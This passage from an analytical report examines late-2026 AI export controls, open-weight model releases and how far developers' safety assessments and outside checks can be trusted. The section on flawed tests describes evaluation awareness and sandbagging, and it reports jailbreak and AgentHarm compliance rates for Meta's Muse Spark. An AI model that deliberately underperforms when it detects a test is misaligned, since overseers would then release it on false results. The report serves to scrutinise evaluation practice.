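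Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* reports that DeepSeek is training its next flagship model, V5, on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, although China is at least ten years behind in making the best chips. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the gap with American models to widen at first, but thinks the pressure could eventually make Chinese AI less vulnerable to foreign controls. The rule therefore delays the danger Amodei ranks first, but similar controls may not work again.

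The rule has been in force since 19 November. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) adds that guidance of 1 December gives some operators already supplying covered services until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue. Officials will judge each request separately, so the effect depends on how many they approve.

### American open releases

The positive remedy is to offer the world something better than Chinese models. Besides Meta's Muse Spark Open, there is Beam, the first open model from the American start-up Reflection AI. Published in October, it has 501 billion parameters and is meant for programming and agents. Nvidia has invested about $800 million in Reflection AI and was reportedly discussing a closer role. Nvidia earns money when people run any developer's models on its chips, so it has more reason than OpenAI or Anthropic to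 support open models.

These releases had not clearly overtaken the Chinese models. In Meta's own comparison, Muse Spark Open scored lower than Kimi K3 on a programming test. To win users abroad, American companies may have to publish models closer to their best, but stronger models would give more help to a rival army. They would also make distillation easier, since anyone can question a downloaded model as often as they like without an account that its developer could close. Publishing a model serves the national interest only if allies gain more from it than adversaries do, and the company's tests for weapons and hacking don't measure either gain.

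### China's own limits on openness

Beijing faces a similar choice. In a speech at a Shanghai conference in July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for more open source and for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, reads this as a sign that Beijing wants both but hasn't decided how to balance them. Earlier that month, officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to top Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026).

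On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed controls on exports of 23 AI technologies. Companies would need a licence to export the weights of a large model that passed any of these thresholds, as ChinaTalk describes them:

| Threshold | Chinese models past it by 20 October 2026 |
|---|---|
| 10^26 operations in training | None among released models |
| 2 trillion parameters | Four, including Kimi K3 |
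| In the world's top ten on performance, use, safety or another measure | Depends on which rankings officials choose |

The first threshold is the figure California uses. The second covers large models that Chinese companies train with relatively little computing power, though a developer could stay just below it. The third could cover almost any prominent model.

Open release could continue under the draft. It exempts technology that is already public, so K3's weights would stay available, and The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that exports involving open-source AI could get automatic licences. The draft is stricter about hacking. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists an outright ban on exporting AI that generates malicious code, evades detection and could attack critical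 infrastructure or core government systems. One of the ministry's stated reasons is the fear of misuse by criminals and other non-state groups, which also led American developers to restrict their models.

The consultation closed on 15 November. On 3 December, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer still described the controls as a proposal in *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). A temporary duty to register such exports has applied since October.

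Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot have already reduced the offensive hacking skills of their newest models, and that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen without weights. The companies may have had reasons besides the proposed ban, since the security company CrowdStrike had found hackers using a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. It is also unclear how much skill they removed, because general programming ability restores much of it.

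If this continues, it will affect American decisions too. Thinking Machines justified publishing Inkling by pointing to open models that were already as capable, and the strongest of those are Chinese. Those models will remain available, but if Chinese companies stop publishing their best work, an American developer with a stronger model will have no recent substitute to cite, and releasing it will add more risk. The developer would also have less need to publish to keep other countries from adopting the latest Chinese models.

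## Who checks the developers' assessments, and how reliable are they?

Developers mostly check their own assessments. Government testers and private evaluators also examine many of the strongest models, but in the United States and Britain they depend on the developer's cooperation and can't block a release themselves. The European Union can block a release. The tests are better at showing that a model has a dangerous ability than at showing that it lacks one, so a finding that a model is safe needs more checking than a finding that it is dangerous.

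### Who gains from which answer?

Meta wants as many people as possible to use its models, and finding them dangerous would delay their release. In his August 2026 essay, Zuckerberg wrote that any policy that slowed American releases "even by a month" could put American leadership at risk, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg*. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models, so they gain if customers and governments come to see open ones as unsafe. But they also have to sell the models they assess, so they benefit if people see those models as safe.

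The government and private evaluators who check developers' assessments also have interests of their own. The Trump administration wants American AI to lead the world, and a private evaluator that needs a developer's permission to access its next model has a reason not to offend that developer.

These motives affect how far a verdict given without evidence can be trusted. Suppose that 10 of every 100 new models are dangerous, and that a company that gains from publishing them calls 6 of those 10 safe, along with 89 of the 90 harmless ones. When it calls a model safe, the chance that the model is dangerous falls only from 10 per cent to about 6. When it calls one dangerous, the chance rises to 80 per cent, because it rarely calls a harmless model dangerous. A company that gains from alarm might instead call 9 of the 10 dangerous models and 30 of the 90 harmless ones dangerous. Its warnings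 would be right only 23 per cent of the time, but a model it called safe would have less than a 2 per cent chance of being dangerous.

An admission against a company's interest deserves more weight than a convenient finding, though the latter can still be true. Bias can also arise without dishonesty. Testers who expect to find nothing may stop after a few failed attempts, while those who expect danger keep changing their prompts until something works. Readers can use a company's motive to decide which choices to examine, such as the comparison model or when testing stopped. The motive hardly matters once other people can rerun the test and get the same answer.

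### Where the tests go wrong

Testers can underestimate a model by failing to draw out its full ability. Meta tries to avoid this by running some tests on a version of its model without refusal training. It can't do the same with a competitor's model, which it has to use through an API. In its 2026 reports on Muse Spark and Muse Spark 1.1, Meta left out Claude's scores on biology and chemistry because Claude refused so many questions. Without those scores, it is harder to tell how much Meta's model adds to what was already available.

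Scores can also be too high if a model has already seen the answers. Meta found signs that Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had memorized winning solutions to some of the machine-learning competitions it used as a test.

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Apollo Research, one of the companies that tested Inkling, reported that Muse Spark showed the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had seen, meaning that the model often wrote that it was probably being tested. If a model detects a test of dangerous abilities and deliberately does worse, which researchers call sandbagging, its developer may release it based on a false result.

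Meta found evidence that the model's awareness of being tested had affected its behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations. None of the three concerned dangerous abilities or influenced the decision to release the model, and most of the affected tests came from outside Meta and used publicly available material. On Meta's own tests of dangerous abilities, the model almost never mentioned being tested.

This is fairly good evidence that Muse Spark did not hide its skills, but it relies mainly on what the model wrote, and a model could recognise a test without mentioning it. Meta acknowledged in a footnote that a sufficiently sophisticated model could adjust its answers to make the whole evaluation look credible, and that tests of behaviour alone can't rule this out. Nobody has shown that Muse Spark did this. The problem will get worse if models become better at telling tests from ordinary use.

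Many tests have also become too easy. Muse Spark 1.1 and GPT-5.5 both scored 98.2 per cent on a test of questions about DNA and protein sequences, and GPT-5.5 solved every challenge in Cybench, a set of 40 hacking problems. When several models get almost full marks, the test can't show which of them is more dangerous, or whether the next one is much more dangerous than all of them. A very hard test can hide how close a model is to succeeding. Muse Spark scored zero in April on a test of whole attack scenarios, but a model that completed every step except the last would also score zero.

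Tests that check only an agent's final result can miss what it did along the way. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies these evaluations, told the Associated Press that testers of a flight-booking agent, for example, used to look only at whether it had booked the right flight, and could miss a serious mistake it had made in the process. A hacking test that records only whether the agent found the hidden data could similarly miss an attack on a computer outside the test.

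Safeguards may work in one setting and fail in another, so test results for one product may be a poor guide to the next. In April, Muse Spark refused 98 per cent of the dangerous requests in one biology test. But automated attackers that adapted their questions over several turns got forbidden answers of various kinds 44.6 per cent of the time. When the model could use tools, it complied with 26 per cent of the harmful tasks in a test called AgentHarm. Meta argued that the AgentHarm result did not apply to its product because users could not yet connect the model to such tools. In July, it offered outside developers Muse Spark 1.1, which had that ability. Meta had tested the safeguards again before the release, and the new model complied with 3.4 per cent of the tasks in a checked subset of AgentHarm.

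### Muse Spark before and after its safeguards

In July 2026, Meta concluded that Muse Spark 1.1 operated within its "moderate or lower risk" threshold. The same report gives a less comforting assessment of the model before Meta added its safeguards:

| Danger | Muse Spark, April 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons, before safeguards | High | High |
| Hacking, before safeguards | Moderate or lower | High not ruled out |
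| Loss of control | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower |
| All three, after safeguards | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower |

The ratings are consistent because the last row describes a model that people can reach only through Meta's filters and monitoring. But someone who reads only that row would miss that the model became much better at hacking between April and July, when its Cybench score rose from 65.4 to 92.9 per cent. Meta's main reason for the April hacking rating was the model's lack of skill, which no longer applied about three months later.

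Meta's rating of Muse Spark 1.1, "High not ruled out", was more cautious than the model's scores strictly required, which counts in the company's favour. The model completed only 0.5 per cent of the full attack scenarios, compared with 26 per cent for GPT-5.5, so it was still far behind the leading models at sustained attacks.

For anyone who downloads a model, the ratings before safeguards are more relevant. Muse Spark Open is based on a later version than either version in the table, so the July ratings are better evidence about it than the April ones, and they make publishing it harder to justify.

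Outsiders can't fully check how the safeguards brought the rating down. Meta published how often the model refused dangerous requests, but did not describe all of its safeguards, because disclosure could help people get around them. That justifies withholding the details from the public, but not from an independent tester who has agreed to keep them confidential.

Zuckerberg wants personal agents to have a fully private mode in which even Meta can't see what users do. This could also weaken a safeguard, because Meta's July assessment depends partly on monitoring users' activity. If Meta offered a private mode with a model as capable as Muse Spark 1.1, it would need either a new assessment or a way to detect misuse without seeing the conversations.

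### What government testers can and can't do

Government testers can get access to models that ordinary researchers can't. Doolpa (2026), citing CNBC and Reuters, reports that American developers agreed to give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. AISI had similar access to OpenAI's Astra models. Governments also know things about weapons and hostile states that companies don't, so they can test for threats that a developer might never think of.

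AISI publishes detailed results, including facts that weaken them, such as the router error in Zero Energy. Readers can therefore judge whether a score is too high or too low. But AISI has no legal power to demand a model or forbid a release, and a developer that disliked its findings could stop cooperating.

CAISI has become less useful to the public. In November 2026, it had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but no permanent leader, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. Its director was hired and fired within days in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The agency had also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. Two former officials said the White House had asked the agency's staff to report informally to a White House office.

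Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the agency more attention and money. It gets only $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, and that whole amount would pay for just five laboratory trials like Active Site's. But more money won't help outsiders judge a model if the agency keeps its results private.

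Time also limits what testers can do. An early draft of Trump's June order gave the government up to 90 days with a model before other partners got it, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The 30 days in the final order are long enough to run an existing test, but AISI needed five months to build Zero Energy. If a government waits for a new kind of model before designing a test for it, the test probably won't be ready in time.

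Participation in the review is voluntary, but *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026, Wall Street Journal) reported that industry executives thought skipping it would be risky, particularly if safety concerns came up afterwards. The executives had just seen the government use export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5.

### Why the US left open-weight models out

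On 4 August 2026, administration officials told developers that the government would not run its voluntary tests on open-weight models, according to two sources in CNA's *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models*. The tests would cover closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking skills. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that Chinese open models were exempt too. The guidelines also bar officials from using them to restrict open models after release, according to AInauten's *Trump’s AI testing plan is limited and vague*, which summarises Axios's reporting.

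The administration has not published its reasons for leaving open models out of voluntary testing. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, came closest to explaining it when he said that open-source AI had a "tremendous role" and that the government wanted to support American versions of it. He also argued that formal regulation would stifle innovation and be out of date within 48 hours. These are reasons to keep testing voluntary and flexible, but they don't explain why a voluntary test should exclude open models.

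The Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026) defends the exemption more directly. It argues that open and closed models have different lifecycles and security properties, so identical treatment "would create paperwork without producing equal protection". The difference is real, but it supports the opposite conclusion at least as well, because testing before release matters more for an open model, whose weights nobody can recall once they are published.

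A better argument for the exemption is that Chinese developers probably won't submit their models to an American agency, and CAISI can test those models without permission once they are available. Leaving Chinese models out of the scheme therefore does little harm, but leaving out American ones does more because officials lose the chance to warn the developers in time.

The exemption may not last. A day after the meeting, Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials were considering extending the framework to open-weight models. There seem to be no reports of a change as of early December, but outsiders might not learn of one. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the government finished the framework in August but kept it private.

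Some members of Congress want to replace the voluntary system. The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would make developers of covered models give the National Security Agency access before release. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the agency would have 30 days to look for abilities that might enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and could take 30 more. The developer would generally have to follow its recommendations, but could go ahead if the government missed the deadline. The bill would add the biological test that Trump's order lacks. One of its sponsors, Josh Gottheimer, argues that private testers don't have the capacity or the security clearances for this work. In November, the bill was still with House committees.

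### Checks that companies have promised to accept

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

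Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new legal requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). On 3 December, the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the month. *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (CNA, 2026) adds that they committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and would "aim to" have their board committees meet by then. So in early December it was too soon to judge the audits.

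The accord would at least require someone outside each company to review its controls. But each company chooses and pays its own auditor, and the accord does not specify a testing method. Companies in other industries also hire their own financial auditors, but those auditors follow common standards and can face legal penalties for a bad audit. AI has no comparable standards yet. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers' safety practices often don't match established risk management and may even undermine it. An auditor could confirm that a company follows its own procedures without learning whether those procedures are effective.

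The signatories may write the missing standards themselves. The White House has set up a Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to implement the accord. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Clayton may let the industry create a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security. Common standards would make assessments easier to compare, though companies might write rules they already meet.

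Embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work inside a developer over a long period, could see more than an auditor who visits occasionally. They might notice, for instance, that testers had stopped early or that managers had changed a threshold after seeing the results. Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in September, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, promised to match the commitment. However, the Associated Press pointed out that the companies can still limit what evaluators see and end the arrangement. The promise would be stronger if evaluators could publish their findings without the company's approval and the company could not dismiss them for doing so.

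Meta is giving a similar role to its own board. Its independent directors will approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether releases meet them, according to Axios. The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg announced this in the same August statement that asked for lower barriers to American open models. Independent directors have less to gain personally from a quick release than the managers who built the model. But they depend on Meta's staff for information, and Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes that elect them.

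### Which checks have legal force?

The European Union has the broadest legal powers. Under its AI Act, a developer of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" must test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The law presumes such a risk when training takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. It would therefore cover the largest Chinese models if their developers offered them in Europe. Open-weight models above the EU threshold must meet the safety duties too.

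Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But developers don't need the Commission's approval before releasing a model, and a recall would not retrieve copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

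California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. This makes voluntary promises legally binding, but the company still decides what to promise, and it can change the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons.

| Check | Legally binding? | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing by CAISI or AISI | No | No |
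| White House accord | No | Only if the company chooses to act |
| Embedded evaluators | No | Only if the company chooses to act |
| Meta's independent directors | No, it is Meta's own rule | Possibly, if Meta accepts their verdict |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | No, but the state can seek fines |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes, mostly after release |
| US export controls | Yes | Yes, as with Fable 5 |

Only the EU and the US government can stop a release. The EU has published its rules, but a developer can avoid them by keeping a model out of Europe. Although the US government acted against Fable 5 within days, it gave no public explanation.

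### What would an outsider need to see?

Someone who wanted to reproduce a developer's conclusion would need more than a table of scores. The developer would have to publish, or give to a trusted tester:

- the exact version of the model, and whether it still had its refusal training and filters
- the prompts, software tools, number of attempts and token budget for each test, with the failed runs as well as the successful ones
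- the names and versions of the models it used for comparison
- how it attacked its own safeguards, and for how long
- how it got from the scores to the rating, including what result would have led to a different decision

Meta's reports are long and unusually detailed, but they don't meet this standard. For example, outsiders can't repeat the April comparison with three open-weight models because the report doesn't name them. On a jailbreak test with the same name in both reports, attacks on the original Muse Spark succeeded 44.6 per cent of the time in April's report and 25.2 per cent in July's. Gemini 3.1 Pro's figure also fell, from 81.7 to 51 per cent, so Meta probably changed the attacks or the scoring. There may be a good reason for the change, but a reader who compares the headline figures can't tell how much of the improvement came from better safeguards.

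Other developers publish much less. The Centre for Future Generations notes that within weeks of OpenAI releasing gpt-oss, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without comparable evaluations. They may have tested the models carefully in private, but nobody outside the companies can know.

Shared tests would help. In December, Nvidia published Model Risk Bench, a free set of tests and definitions that it built with Microsoft and other companies, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026). Nvidia benefits if open models look safe, but anyone can inspect and run the tests. However, developers can train on public tests, and models may recognise them. Some of the behaviour that Meta traced to evaluation awareness appeared on tests with public material. A sensible compromise is to publish the method and some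 sample questions, and let an independent body keep a fresh set of questions private.

That body would also need to see details too dangerous to publish, such as which steps towards a weapon a model got right. AISI could do this for models whose developers cooperate. New York state launched a research centre in November with a remit to test frontier systems independently (Daws, 2026, *New York launches frontier AI centre at SUNY Binghamton*). It can test any model it can download or buy access to, but it will need the developer's help to test a closed model without its safeguards.

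Open-weight models are the easiest to check, because anyone with enough computing power can remove the refusals and repeat the developer's tests without asking permission. But potential attackers get the model at the same time as testers, unless the developer shares the weights with testers before publishing them.
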